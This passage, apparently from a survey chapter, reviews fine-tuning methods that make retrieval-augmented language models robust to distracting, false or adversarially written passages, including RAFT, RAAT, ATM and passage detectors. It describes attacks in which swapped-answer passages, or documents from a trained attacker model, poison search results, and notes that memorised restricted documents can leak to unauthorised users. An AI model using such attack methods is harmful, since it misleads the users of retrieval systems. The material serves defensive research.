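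A model that never saw a document in training or testing did about as well as RAFT on these two datasets. It must have learned what it needed from questions and answers alone, and some of RAFT's success may come from the same kind of memorised knowledge. Testing the RAFT model without documents would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues do not report that test.

Memory was clearly not enough on HotpotQA, where the model without documents scored 6.38. But much of RAFT's lead there comes from weak baselines. Llama-2 with documents but no fine-tuning scored 0.03, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to answers in the wrong style. The largest gains they quote, 35.25 points on HotpotQA and 76.35 on Torch Hub, are over this model. GPT-3.5 with retrieval and no fine-tuning beat RAFT on HotpotQA by about 6 points.

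RAFT also adds both documents and reasoning to the training examples, and the short-answer version helps to separate their effects. On HotpotQA, it scored 25.62 with documents, compared with 4.41 for the model fine-tuned without them, and reasoning added about another 10 points. On PubMedQA, the short-answer version scored 3.3 points below the model fine-tuned without documents, so RAFT's small lead there depended on the reasoning. The software datasets are harder to interpret because their original answers already include some reasoning. On Torch Hub, the short-answer version did slightly better than the reasoned one.

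Zhang and colleagues suggest that short answers let the loss fall quickly and lead to overfitting. Reasoned answers also give the model more practice in finding the relevant sentence, because the model has to quote that sentence before answering. Other researchers have trained models to assess every passage in this way, including the useless ones.

### How often to leave the document out

The best value of *P* was 40% on Natural Questions, 60% on TriviaQA and 100% on HotpotQA, so on HotpotQA it was best never to leave the gold document out.

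Leaving the gold document out of some training examples helped on two datasets, even though every test prompt in this experiment contained that document and four distractors. Memorising facts during training might explain this, since RAFT's training and test questions are about the same documents. The experiment did not measure whether memorising helps the model answer when search fails, which is the more obvious benefit.

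*DACL-RAG* (2025) gives another reason to leave the gold document out of some training examples. It attributes one method's poor results under ordinary retrieval to training data that always included a gold document. Ordinary search results often lack one, so the training data did not match the test.

In the idealised model introduced earlier, leaving out the right document lowers the best copying rate. With *P* at 80%, a fifth of the training answers lack support in the prompt, and the best rate is 80% for a model that has memorised no training answers. It falls to 60% once the model has memorised half of them, and to zero at 80%. A real model can often detect that the right document is missing, so its copying rate need not fall this far. But the more training answers it memorises, the less it gains from reading.

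The best number of distractors also varied by dataset. When test prompts contained the top three search results, models did best when trained with three distractors per prompt on Natural Questions, two on TriviaQA and one on HotpotQA. Training on gold documents alone often gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used four distractors in their main experiments.

### Reading some chapters and memorising others

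RAFT normally shows the model each question either always with its gold document or always without it. *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) argues that this determines how the model learns each fact. The model has little need to memorise an answer it can read in the document, but when the document is missing, it has to memorise the answer and may learn to ignore documents on that subject. The paper calls this conditional memorisation bias.

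To test the idea on facts the model did not already know, they used two IBM technical manuals published after Mistral-7B's training cutoff. A larger model wrote questions and answers covering most of the text. For the first manual, they trained one version of Mistral with the right document always missing for chapters 1 to 3 and always present for chapters 4 and 5, and another with a random mixture for every chapter. The table shows recall.

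| Test questions | Search at test time | Fixed by chapter | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters 1–3 (always missing in training) | Found the right document | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Chapters 1–3 | Missed it | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Chapters 4–5 (always present in training) | Found the right document | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Chapters 4–5 | Missed it | 68.1 | 75.0 |

The model with the fixed assignment fell furthest behind the mixture in the situations it had not practised. It was about 7 points worse at remembering chapters 4 and 5 and 4 points worse at reading about chapters 1 to 3. This is the clearest evidence that leaving documents out affects both memory and reading, and that the effect can depend on the subject of the question.

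Bhushan and colleagues' conclusion that the model learned to always ignore documents about chapters 1 to 3 is too strong. The model's recall was higher when search found the right document (76.0) than when it didn't (71.3), although the questions in the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Their simplest remedy, CA-RAFT, trains the model on every question both with and without its document. Their full method, PA-RAG, also trains on an average of about 4.6 wordings of each question's answer. It randomly assigns each wording to the group with the document or the group without it, so most questions appear in both. PA-RAG also adds a phrase to each question naming the subject it belongs to, and mixes in general questions answered by the original model so that the trained model keeps more of its existing abilities.

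The next table shows the share of answers that another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged correct. Search counts as finding the right document if at least one of the top five passages came from it, even if that passage lacks the answer.

| Model | Manual 1: found | Manual 1: missed | Manual 2: found | Manual 2: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no fine-tuning | 94.1 | 56.4 | 72.5 | 58.9 |
| RAFT | 87.6 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 75.1 |
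| CA-RAFT | 87.5 | 78.3 | 79.9 | 74.8 |
| PA-RAG | **96.1** | **89.8** | **87.4** | **82.8** |

On the first manual, RAFT raised the score by 22 points when search missed the right document and lowered it by 6.5 points when search found it. This would fit a model that had memorised the manual and learned to rely less on documents in general. On the second manual, RAFT improved both scores, so it does not always lower the score when search finds the right document.

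PA-RAG did best in all four columns, but most of its advantage probably came from the extra wordings. Using only one answer per question lowered its recall on the first manual from 77.6 to 72.0. Keeping the extra wordings but assigning all of each question's wordings to the same group lowered it only to 76.2. CA-RAFT, which changes the assignment without adding wordings, did no better than RAFT on the first manual by this judge, though its recall was about 2 points higher. The chapter experiment shows that a fixed assignment can do harm, but the harm seems small when RAFT assigns questions at random, since each chapter then has some questions of both kinds.

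The test also favours memorisation. Bhushan and colleagues split one pool of generated questions at random into training and test sets, so a fact needed for a test question could easily appear in a training answer. The best version of RAFT here included the right document in only 40% of the examples. (They use *p* for the share without it, the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' *P*.)

RAFT lowered Mistral's recall from 46.7 to 35.7 on 50 questions about Wikipedia articles, which Mistral had probably already learned from. But the share of answers that Llama-3.3-70B graded as correct was 78% both before and after RAFT, so the training may have changed the wording of the answers more than their accuracy.

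### Five training contexts for electronic design

Oestreich, Bley and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge and Retrieval Behavior in RAG Fine-Tuning for Electronic Design Automation*, tested a task with longer answers, in which the model expands a user's brief description of an electronic device into a full project description with help from retrieved text. They trained five versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 12,000 or so project descriptions, changing only the context.

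One version was trained without context, and another always with relevant text. The "PA-RAG" version used each request twice, once with relevant text and once with random text. The "RAFT" version also used each request twice, once with random text and once with a noisy context, which could mix relevant and random text. It therefore did not have the fixed assignment that Bhushan and colleagues criticise. The last version used each request in all four conditions.

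Common word-overlap measures missed large factual errors, so Oestreich and colleagues broke each response into small claims, such as "regulator, maximum current, 5 A". They then used a language model to check whether the user's request, the retrieved context or the reference description supported each claim. Below, F1 measures how well the response's claims agree with those in the reference, and "from context" is the share of the response's claims that the retrieved text supports.

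| Training context | Relevant text: F1 | Relevant text: from context | Random text: F1 | Random text: from context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.6 | 30.8% | 59.1 | 9.5% |
| None | 64.0 | 36.4% | 65.8 | 6.2% |
| Relevant only | 66.1 | 37.4% | 31.7 | 38.8% |
| RAFT | 66.6 | 41.1% | 67.3 | 3.3% |
| PA-RAG | 68.8 | 41.3% | 67.6 | 3.0% |
| All four | 68.3 | 36.6% | 70.1 | 3.8% |

When the text was random, the version trained only on relevant text had an F1 about half that of the untrained model. Random text supported a slightly larger share of the trained version's claims (38.8%) than relevant text did (37.4%). ROUGE-1, a word-overlap score, rose by 3.8 points in the same test, probably because the responses still sounded like the references.

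With RAFT and PA-RAG, relevant text supported about 41% of the models' claims and random text supported 3%. This gap overstates how much the models changed their behaviour, because the researchers derived the request, the relevant text and the reference from the same product description. A model that ignored the context could still make many claims that the relevant text happens to support, while random text would support few of them.

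The F1 scores with no context are a better baseline for measuring how much the models gained from relevant text. PA-RAG scored 67.5 without context and 68.8 with relevant text, and RAFT scored 64.8 and 66.6. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs. The experiment is good evidence that the training stopped models from following random text, but weaker evidence that they still made full use of relevant text.

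Oestreich and colleagues also measured memory directly. Let *G* be the claims in a response, and *R*, *C* and *U* the subsets of *G* that the reference, the context and the user's request support. Parametric knowledge precision (PKP) is the share of correct claims among those that came from neither the request nor the context:

$$\text{PKP} = \frac{|R \setminus (C \cup U)|}{|G \setminus (C \cup U)|}$$

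An older measure, self-knowledge, divides the same numerator, the number of correct claims from memory, by all the claims in the response. Suppose 40 of 100 claims come from memory and 30 of those are correct. PKP is 75% and self-knowledge is 30%. If better context reduces the claims from memory to 20, of which 15 are correct, PKP is still 75% but self-knowledge falls to 15%. The claims from memory are as accurate as before, but there are fewer of them. About 75% of the variation in self-knowledge between retrieval conditions came from changes in how much the model used its memory.

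With no context at test time, PKP rose from 54% before fine-tuning to 73%, both for RAFT and for the version trained only on relevant text, whose training examples always included the right text. So in this task, leaving out the right text wasn't necessary for the model to gain domain knowledge. The RAFT version's PKP was higher with random text, at 80%, but these figures come from 128 test prompts per condition and a judge that agreed with people about 80% of the time.

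### Later tests of RAFT

A larger test did not reproduce RAFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning with retrieval. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B on 3,577 questions for nuclear reactor operators, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with RAFT. Both versions were trained to produce the same step-by-step answers, but only the RAFT version had retrieved passages in its training prompts. On 697 exam questions, with retrieved passages provided at test time, the ordinary version scored 79.8% and the RAFT version 77.5%. When the handbooks were split into passages differently, the scores were 77.6% and 75.5%.

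The lead is only about 15 questions in each case, but it held for both reactor types and both ways of splitting the text. One likely reason the result differs from the original RAFT paper's is that both versions here learned from reasoned answers, so RAFT no longer had that advantage.

The RAFT training data was also flawed because the model that wrote the step-by-step answers saw passages from one search system, while the model in training saw passages from another. Some answers may therefore rely on facts missing from the training prompt. Hwang and colleagues suggest this as a cause but did not test it. Li and colleagues linked the same problem to models ignoring their passages. RAFT normally creates it deliberately by leaving out gold documents, but this version did not, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best value of *P*.

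In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original recipe, with *P* at 70%. But they instructed the model writing the targets to note in its answer when the documents did not settle the question, which removes much of the pressure to memorise. They trained three small models on only 150 to 200 examples about the rules of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre.

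RAFT raised all three models' scores by 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, reached the same score without training when its prompt included three worked examples. The score combines how well the retrieved text supports the answer, how rarely the two conflict and how many of the text's obligations the answer covers.

A test without documents raises doubts about what the score measures. Before any fine-tuning, two of the models scored only about 0.01 lower without documents than with them, although their answers misstated the rules and cited nothing. Vague answers scored well because they rarely contradicted the text. Coverage of obligations, a more informative measure, was 0.17 for Qwen without documents, 0.30 with them and 0.41 after RAFT, which suggests that the trained model used more of what it was shown.

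Memorisation can also be a security problem. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (Shi, Kazda and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for chip designers at IBM, where some documents are restricted to certain staff. The search system can withhold a restricted document from a user, but it can't remove what the model memorised from that document during training.

To check for memorised answers, Shi and colleagues asked the trained model 100 of its training questions again, with the source document removed from the search results. Its answers were slightly more similar to the references than the untrained model's, scoring 76.6 instead of 74.9. They see this as a sign of some memorisation. The evidence is weak, because the score rose more on new questions with the source present. The model may only have learned the style of the answers.

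Shi and colleagues then removed the source from 10% of the training examples and set "I don't know" as the target, whereas RAFT still trains the model to answer when the document is missing. The model declined 64 of the 100 questions whose source was missing, up from none, but it also declined 8 of 100 questions whose source was available. Since neither version solved the problem, they recommend training only on documents that every user may see, or training a separate model for each group of users.

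## Training on the most damaging passage and learning to spot false text: RAAT

With RetRobust and RAFT, the developer chooses the training passages before training begins. But a model learns little from more passages of a kind it can already ignore. Retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT), the method of Fang and colleagues, instead tests several passages on the model at every step and trains mainly on the most harmful one. It also trains the model to classify the passages in its prompt.

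### Four versions of each question

Each question appears in four prompts, and the target is the true answer in all of them. (Knowledge-aware fine-tuning would reward the false answer in the last one.)

| Version | What the prompt contains | Where the added passage comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | One gold passage | (none) |
| Easy distractor | Gold passage and an off-topic one | The search results for another question, at random |
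| Hard distractor | Gold passage and an on-topic one without the answer | The most relevant of ten search results, leaving out the gold passages |
| Counterfactual | Gold passage and a false one | A gold passage with the answer swapped |

Fang and colleagues built RAG-Bench, their training and test sets, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. They kept only questions for which the search system found at least two gold passages, presumably so that one could stay true while a program altered the other. This removed about half of the Natural Questions test items, including all those for which the search system found no gold passage. They then drew 1,500 training questions and 1,000 test questions from each dataset.

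### One training step

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Researchers first developed it largely for image recognition. Fang and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{da \in DA}\mathcal{L}(\theta, da(x), y)\Big]$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the true answer, θ the model's weights and *DA* the set of four versions. The inner part finds the version with the largest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, averaged over the training questions.

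At each step, the program computes the ordinary answer loss on all four versions. It takes the largest, L_max, and adds a penalty for the gap between it and the smallest, L_min:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + w_{\text{reg}}\,(\mathcal{L}_{\max} - \mathcal{L}_{\min})^2$$

The full loss also includes a classification loss, L_cls:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAAT}} = w_{\text{ada}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} + w_{\text{cls}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

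The weights are 0.1 for the gap penalty, 2 for the adversarial loss and 1 for the classification loss.

Suppose the question is who plays Jason, and the loss is 0.4 with the gold passage alone, 0.5 with the easy distractor, 0.9 with the Gerhardt biography and 1.2 with the false passage about Billy Miller. The gap between the highest and lowest losses is 0.8 and its square is 0.64, so the adversarial loss is 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 1.264. Doubling this gives 2.528, and adding a classification loss of, say, 0.7 brings the total to 3.228.

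The gradient, which sets the direction of the weight update, shows what the penalty does. Writing Δ for the gap,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{ada}} = (1 + 2w_{\text{reg}}\Delta)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\max} - 2w_{\text{reg}}\Delta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\min}$$

In the example, the largest loss gets a weight of 1.16 and the smallest gets −0.16. The update therefore mainly pushes down the loss on the Billy Miller version, but it also slightly pushes up the loss on the version with only the gold passage. The two versions in between have no effect on this part of the update. The penalty shrinks as the gap between the largest and smallest losses closes, whether the model handles the false passage better or the gold passage worse.

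The classifier is a single layer of weights attached to the language model. It uses the model's internal state to predict which of the four versions is in the prompt, so the model doesn't generate the label as text. Fang and colleagues hope that learning to classify will change the internal state in ways that also help the model answer questions. The gold-alone class is easy to recognise because its prompt has one passage and the others have two. Sun and colleagues later trained a similar four-way classifier, but theirs predicts whether the answer is in the model's memory, the passages, both or neither.

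### What RAAT improved

Fang and colleagues compared RAAT with four other ways of fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows how much F1 drops when a counterfactual passage is added to the gold one.

| Training passages | Gold alone | With easy distractor | With hard distractor | With false passage | Average | Lost to false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
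| No fine-tuning | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 | 56.68 | 13.75 |
| Gold only | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 | 7.23 |
| RetRobust's recipe | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 | 4.64 |
| Top two search results | 80.04 | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 | 6.94 |
| All four versions, no selection | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 | 2.22 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 | 0.86 |

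RAAT averaged 9.85 points higher than training on gold passages only. It also scored 6.84 points higher when the prompt contained only a gold passage, so much of the average gain is not due to robustness. The last column measures robustness better, and RAAT did best there too.

Training on all four versions of each question accounted for most of the improvement, raising the average by 7.77 points over gold-only training and reducing the drop caused by a false passage from 7.23 to 2.22. Selecting the worst version and adding the penalty and classifier raised the average by another 2.08 points.

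The last two methods also used more training data. Training on all four versions means 18,000 prompts instead of 4,500, and RAAT computes losses on the same four versions. RetRobust uses one version per question and includes no deliberately false passages. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra training, especially the rise from 80.31 to 85.47 on gold passages alone. Training on gold passages for four times as long would have tested this, but Fang and colleagues did not include that comparison.

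Removing RAAT's classifier lowered average F1 from 86.35 to 85.86. Removing the gap penalty instead lowered it to 85.63, and the entire net decline came from easy distractors. F1 with an easy distractor dropped from 86.80 to 83.92, while F1 with a false passage rose from 86.29 to 87.02.

A count of the selected versions helps to explain this. Over 9,000 updates, RAAT tended to choose hard distractors and false passages, so the model had little practice with easy distractors. It is less clear why the penalty would help. Fang and colleagues say it stops the model from specialising in one kind of noise, but it acts only on the largest and smallest losses. If an easy distractor has the smallest loss, the penalty pushes that loss up. The paper reports no repeated runs, and differences of half a point on 3,000 questions could arise by chance.

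### How does the model know which passage is true?

When the prompt contains both a gold passage and a false one, the two give different answers and the model has to choose between them. If it chose at random, it would lose roughly half its correct answers. RAAT's exact match (EM) score fell only from 83.07 to 82.10.

Memory probably can't explain most of these choices. Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B without passages on the full test sets of the same three datasets. By their fairly strict standard, it could answer about 7% of Natural Questions, 29% of TriviaQA and 14% of WebQuestions. The questions in RAG-Bench may be easier, and a model can sometimes recognise a name it couldn't have produced, but these figures are still far below 82%.

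The model may instead have learned to spot the traces that answer swapping leaves in a passage, such as a surname that no longer refers to anyone. Even models trained only on gold passages had some clue, because adding a false passage lowered their EM only from 74.03 to 65.40, a much smaller drop than if they had chosen between the passages at random. The order of the passages could be another clue, since Fang and colleagues do not say whether the gold passage always came first.

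The RAAT paper also looks for signs that the model had learned to recognise noise, by plotting its internal states with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. After RAAT, prompts with a false passage formed a clearly separate group, while the other three kinds of prompt stayed close together. The plots for gold-only training and RetRobust showed no such separation. This suggests that the RAAT model represents something distinctive about prompts with a false passage, but that could simply be the presence of two competing answers, which is easier to detect than which answer is right.

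Every RAAT prompt includes the gold passage, in both training and testing. RAAT therefore teaches a model to choose between a true passage and an altered one, which is different from resisting a false passage that appears alone. These experiments don't show what the model would do if a search for Jason returned only the Billy Miller passage. They also never require the model to answer from memory when search fails.

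### RAAT on ordinary search results

Three other groups have tested RAAT on ordinary search results, which often lack a gold passage. Ding and colleagues compared it with the simpler ways of choosing training passages described earlier and with a second special loss, invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM adds up the losses in all retrieval conditions and penalises their variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRM}} = \sum_{e=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_e + \beta\,\text{Var}(\mathcal{L}_1,\dots,\mathcal{L}_m)$$

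The four losses in the Jason example sum to 3.0 and have a variance of about 0.10. All four versions contribute to each update, whereas RAAT's adversarial loss uses only two.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a second test in *CL-RAG*, a method also published as *DACL-RAG*. They train the model in three stages of increasing difficulty. In the easy stage, the prompt has a gold passage and a short rewrite of it that focuses on the question. In the middle stage, it has ordinary search results. In the hard stage, a program replaces one of those results with an off-topic passage or a rewritten false one. For example, one false rewrite changes the director of the 1969 film *More* from Barbet Schroeder to Pierre Cardin.

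Each column below shows the average F1 over four datasets. The two groups used different search settings and partly different datasets, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training | Ding and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Ding and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.08 | 45.97 | 56.70 |
| Gold passages | 51.49 | 56.71 | 57.64 |
| RetRobust | 52.16 | 58.48 | 63.47 |
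| RAAT | 50.99 | 54.44 | 47.39 |
| IRM | 57.72 | 58.00 | (not tested) |
| Top search result | 53.50 | 59.02 | (not tested) |
| Three stages | (not tested) | (not tested) | 65.32 |

RAAT scored below training on gold passages in all three columns, and in Wang and colleagues' test it scored 9 points below the untrained model. Its one success was on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, where its EM of 42.91 was the highest of any method Ding and colleagues tried.

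A likely reason for these results is that RAAT teaches a model to expect a gold passage every time, while ordinary search results often lack one. The third group, Sun and colleagues, found a matching pattern when they compared RAAT with RetRobust on the top three search results. RAAT was good at using gold passages, while RetRobust was better at answering from memory when the passages were unhelpful. Ding and colleagues instead suggest that extra loss terms interfere once a model is already fairly robust. They describe only the adversarial part of RAAT's loss, so their version may have lacked the classifier, although removing it made little difference in the original experiments.

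IRM also lost its advantage with the stronger model. It beat the top search result by more than 4 points on Llama-2-7B but trailed it by a point on Llama-3-8B. There is therefore little reason to use a special loss for ordinary search with Llama-3-8B, though both models are now old.

### A second model that writes the false passages

RAAT chooses among three prepared passages, which stay the same throughout training. The hard distractors that Amiraz and colleagues select by score are also fixed in advance. In *ATM* (adversarial tuning multi-agent system), Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) instead use a second language model, the attacker, to write new false documents, and train it to write more damaging ones as the first model improves.

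The attacker is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. It takes the question and one highly ranked document and generates a similar document with misleading content. A program adds several of these fabricated documents to the search results and shuffles the list. The generator, which answers the question, is Llama-2-7B.

To judge a fabrication *d*′, the program gives it to the generator with no other document and computes the perplexity of the true answer *a*:

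$$\text{PPL}(a \mid q, d') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, d')\Big)$$

Here *T* is the answer's length in tokens. Perplexity is high when the generator gives the true answer a low probability. If the generator gives "Steve" a probability of 0.5 and then "Burton" 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.5. If a fabrication about Billy Miller lowers these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.5, the perplexity rises to about 4.5. For each question, the fabrications that produce the highest and lowest perplexity form a pair, and direct preference optimisation trains the attacker to write more like the one that produces the highest. This should also discourage fabrications that contain the right answer, since they would lower the perplexity.

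The generator then trains on the attacked list *D*′ with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MITO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(a \mid q, D') + \alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big[P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D)\,\big\|\,P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, D')\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the true answer. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the generator's probabilities change between the normal list *D* and the attacked list, and is zero when they don't change.

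A generator that ignored every document would also have a KL term of zero, so the term cannot by itself train a generator to ignore some documents and use others. RAAT's gap penalty has the same weakness. In both methods, only the loss on the true answer trains the model to use the documents, and only on questions it can't already answer from memory.

Before the adversarial rounds, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the generator to answer questions with normal retrieved documents, with a single document and with no document, and to pick out the gold document. They tested it with five search results and five fabrications written by Mixtral-8×7B, another Mistral model. The table shows F1 scores.

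| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 32.27 | 39.98 | 22.34 |
| RetRobust, 13B | 56.72 | 65.46 | 51.39 |
| RAAT, 7B | 55.28 | 68.02 | 52.03 |
| ATM, 7B, before adversarial rounds | 55.73 | 70.01 | 54.26 |
| ATM after one round | 58.90 | 70.22 | 55.30 |
| ATM after two rounds | **63.23** | **72.30** | **56.31** |
| ATM after three rounds | 62.72 | 71.06 | 56.02 |

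RAAT did much better here than on ordinary search results. It roughly matched a RetRobust model almost twice its size, perhaps because fabricated documents are closer to the false passages it trained on. But after only its first stage of fine-tuning, which used no attacker, ATM did slightly better than RAAT on all three datasets. The adversarial rounds then added 7.5 points on Natural Questions and about 2 on each of the other two.

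The results depended heavily on α. With α at 0, which removes the KL term, the best F1 on Natural Questions was 57.75, compared with 63.23 at the default of 0.2. With α at 0.5, F1 fell with each round and ended at 49.05, below where it started. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the generator learned to keep its answers the same by using the documents less.

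The results also depended on which model wrote the fabrications. When Llama-3-70B wrote them, RetRobust beat ATM on Natural Questions by 58.17 to 55.05, though ATM kept its lead on the other two datasets. RetRobust's larger size may have helped. On PopQA, a dataset outside ATM's training, the second round of training lowered ATM's F1 from 54.05 to 48.57, below RetRobust's 50.76, even though the two-round model was best on the familiar datasets.

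*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) includes *ATM*'s alternating training of attacker and generator as one part of a larger AI search system.

### A separate detector for altered passages

RAAT's classifier affects the answer only indirectly. Hong and colleagues train a similar classifier, but they also pass its predictions to another model. Their classifier is a single layer inside FiD, which encodes each passage separately before its decoder processes all the encodings together. The classifier classifies one encoding at a time.

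FiD and the detector train together on the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{qa}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{bce}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{contra}}$$

The first loss is the usual one on the true answer. The second is the average error in labelling each passage as altered or original. The third compares the altered passages for a question with the original ones, which keeps the more numerous originals from dominating. With altered passages in the prompt, FiD's average EM on the development set was 38.2 without the detector, 43.0 with the labelling loss and 44.3 with all three losses.

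The detector can also help a larger model. A program adds the detector's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt, stating for example that passages 3 and 5 are altered and that the answer should rest on 1, 2 and 4. For comparison, Hong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages itself. The table shows EM at different shares of altered passages on 1,830 Natural Questions test items, each with five passages.

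| Model | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD trained with the detector | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to find altered passages | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5, given the detector's verdicts | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The detector raised FiD's score by an average of 3.9 points and GPT-3.5's by 3.8. GPT-3.5 was itself poor at detecting altered passages. When a quarter of the passages were altered, only 32% of the ones it flagged had been altered, little better than flagging at random.

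At the highest noise level, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6 using the detector's output, lower than the 36.8 it scored with no passages. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower score to altered passages that the detector missed and to GPT-3.5's tendency to follow whatever is in its prompt.

The test also limits what a detector can achieve. At the 35% level, the program had altered about three quarters of the passages that contained the answer. The average question had about 2.5 such passages, so if the program chose them independently, roughly half the questions or more had no true passage left. Even a perfect detector could only have led the model to answer these from memory. Hong and colleagues' test is harder than RAAT's in this respect, and closer to the case of a false passage on its own.

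Good detection did not always improve answers by much. When GPT-4 wrote the false passages, the detector found about as many of them as it had swaps, with similar precision, but FiD's average gain on the Natural Questions development set was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.7 for swaps. GPT-3.5, which received the verdicts in words, gained 5.3. FiD may have made less use of the information because its decoder does not receive the verdicts and has to extract the information from the encodings.

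On TriviaQA, with passages rewritten by GPT-4, the detector raised GPT-3.5's average from 57.3 to 64.7. GPT-3.5 scored 64.1 without passages, so the detector undid the harm from the rewritten passages on average, but retrieval brought hardly any benefit.

### One true document and one invented one

In *Finetune-RAG*, Lee, Lin and Tan (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with the ordinary loss and no detector, in 20 steps of 64 examples. Each of their 1,653 examples has a question, a genuine extract from a source such as a legal document, scientific paper or news article, and a fictitious extract written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the target answer, using only the genuine extract.

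Training raised accuracy on the test set from 76.97% to 98.18%, or from about 127 correct answers out of 165 to about 162. Lee and colleagues also tried marking the boundaries of each document with XML-style tags, and accuracy in that format rose from 78.79% to 96.97%. They discuss why plain text might work better, but the final difference between the two formats is only two questions.

GPT-4o judged accuracy from the question, the response and the genuine extract. It marked a response as accurate if every detail in it appeared in that extract, even if it answered only part of the question. A response could therefore fail for repeating the fiction or for adding something true from memory. Since the target answers came entirely from the genuine extract, some of the gain may have come from the model learning to add less. Separate helpfulness scores stayed high, so the model had not simply stopped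 saying much.

The model learned quickly. In the XML format, accuracy dropped to 52.73% after two steps but reached 95.76% after six, when the model had seen only 384 examples. It may have relied on a simple clue, because many of the questions concern particular documents that it is unlikely to remember, and it often has no independent way to tell which extract is genuine. Some false extracts may contain legitimate signs that they are false, such as an old date or a company with a similar name. Otherwise the model may be recognising GPT-4o's style, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the generated text could have such artefacts.

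They also acknowledge that every prompt contains exactly one true and one false document. A model could learn to always reject one of the two, which would be wrong when both are true or both are false. Testing the model on two genuine extracts, or on a fiction written by a person, would show whether it had learned this rule.

### Attacks on the question and the search system

Using different models to write the training and test material makes it harder for a system to succeed by learning one model's style. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) alters questions instead of passages, using Qwen-3-32B to write the training versions and GPT-4o to write the 3,610 test versions. Some altered questions assume something false, some express a sincere but mistaken belief, and others add an unrelated sentence. For example, asking when Billy Miller started his current run as Jason may lead the search system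 towards passages that fit the mistake.

*RAGuard* (2026) applies adversarial training to the retriever instead, so that fewer false passages reach the language model. A language model makes false documents by rewriting gold ones with three kinds of attack, and the retriever trains on a question, a true document and a false one. The loss pushes the true document closer to the question than the false one, by a margin of 0.2. The retriever is a small text encoder that probably stores too few facts to judge most claims, so it too may learn to recognise rewritten text rather than false claims. *RAGuard* also warns that the retriever can partly memorise which documents are gold for its training questions, which makes it less reliable on new ones.

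## Training models to assess passages before they answer: notes and rewards

RAAT assesses passages with a classifier inside the model, and the classifier's output never appears in the answer. Other methods train the model to write out what the passages contribute before it answers. Some train it to imitate written assessments, while others let it write its own and reward the good ones.

### Reading notes in the target answer

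Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Note*, had GPT-4 write reading notes for 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and trained Llama-2-7B to produce them. For a question *q* with passages *d*₁ to *d*ₖ, the target is no longer just the answer *y* but a note on each passage followed by the answer:

$$\{q, d_1, \dots, d_k\} \rightarrow \{n_1, \dots, n_k, y\}$$

GPT-4 worked from instructions and examples that covered three cases. The notes below illustrate them with the Jason question.

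| What the passages offer | Note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The passage names Steve Burton as Jason | Steve Burton |
| Useful context | The passage mentions the actor who took the role in 1991, and that was Steve Burton | Steve Burton |
| Nothing useful, and the model does not know | The passage is about Jason Gerhardt, who played Cooper Barrett | Unknown |

The second and third cases depend on the model's own knowledge, but Llama-2-7B learned from notes that GPT-4 wrote. Because GPT-4 has learned far more facts, some notes probably train the smaller model to answer as if from memory with facts it never learned. RetRobust's GPT-3 filter has the same flaw.

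### What the notes changed

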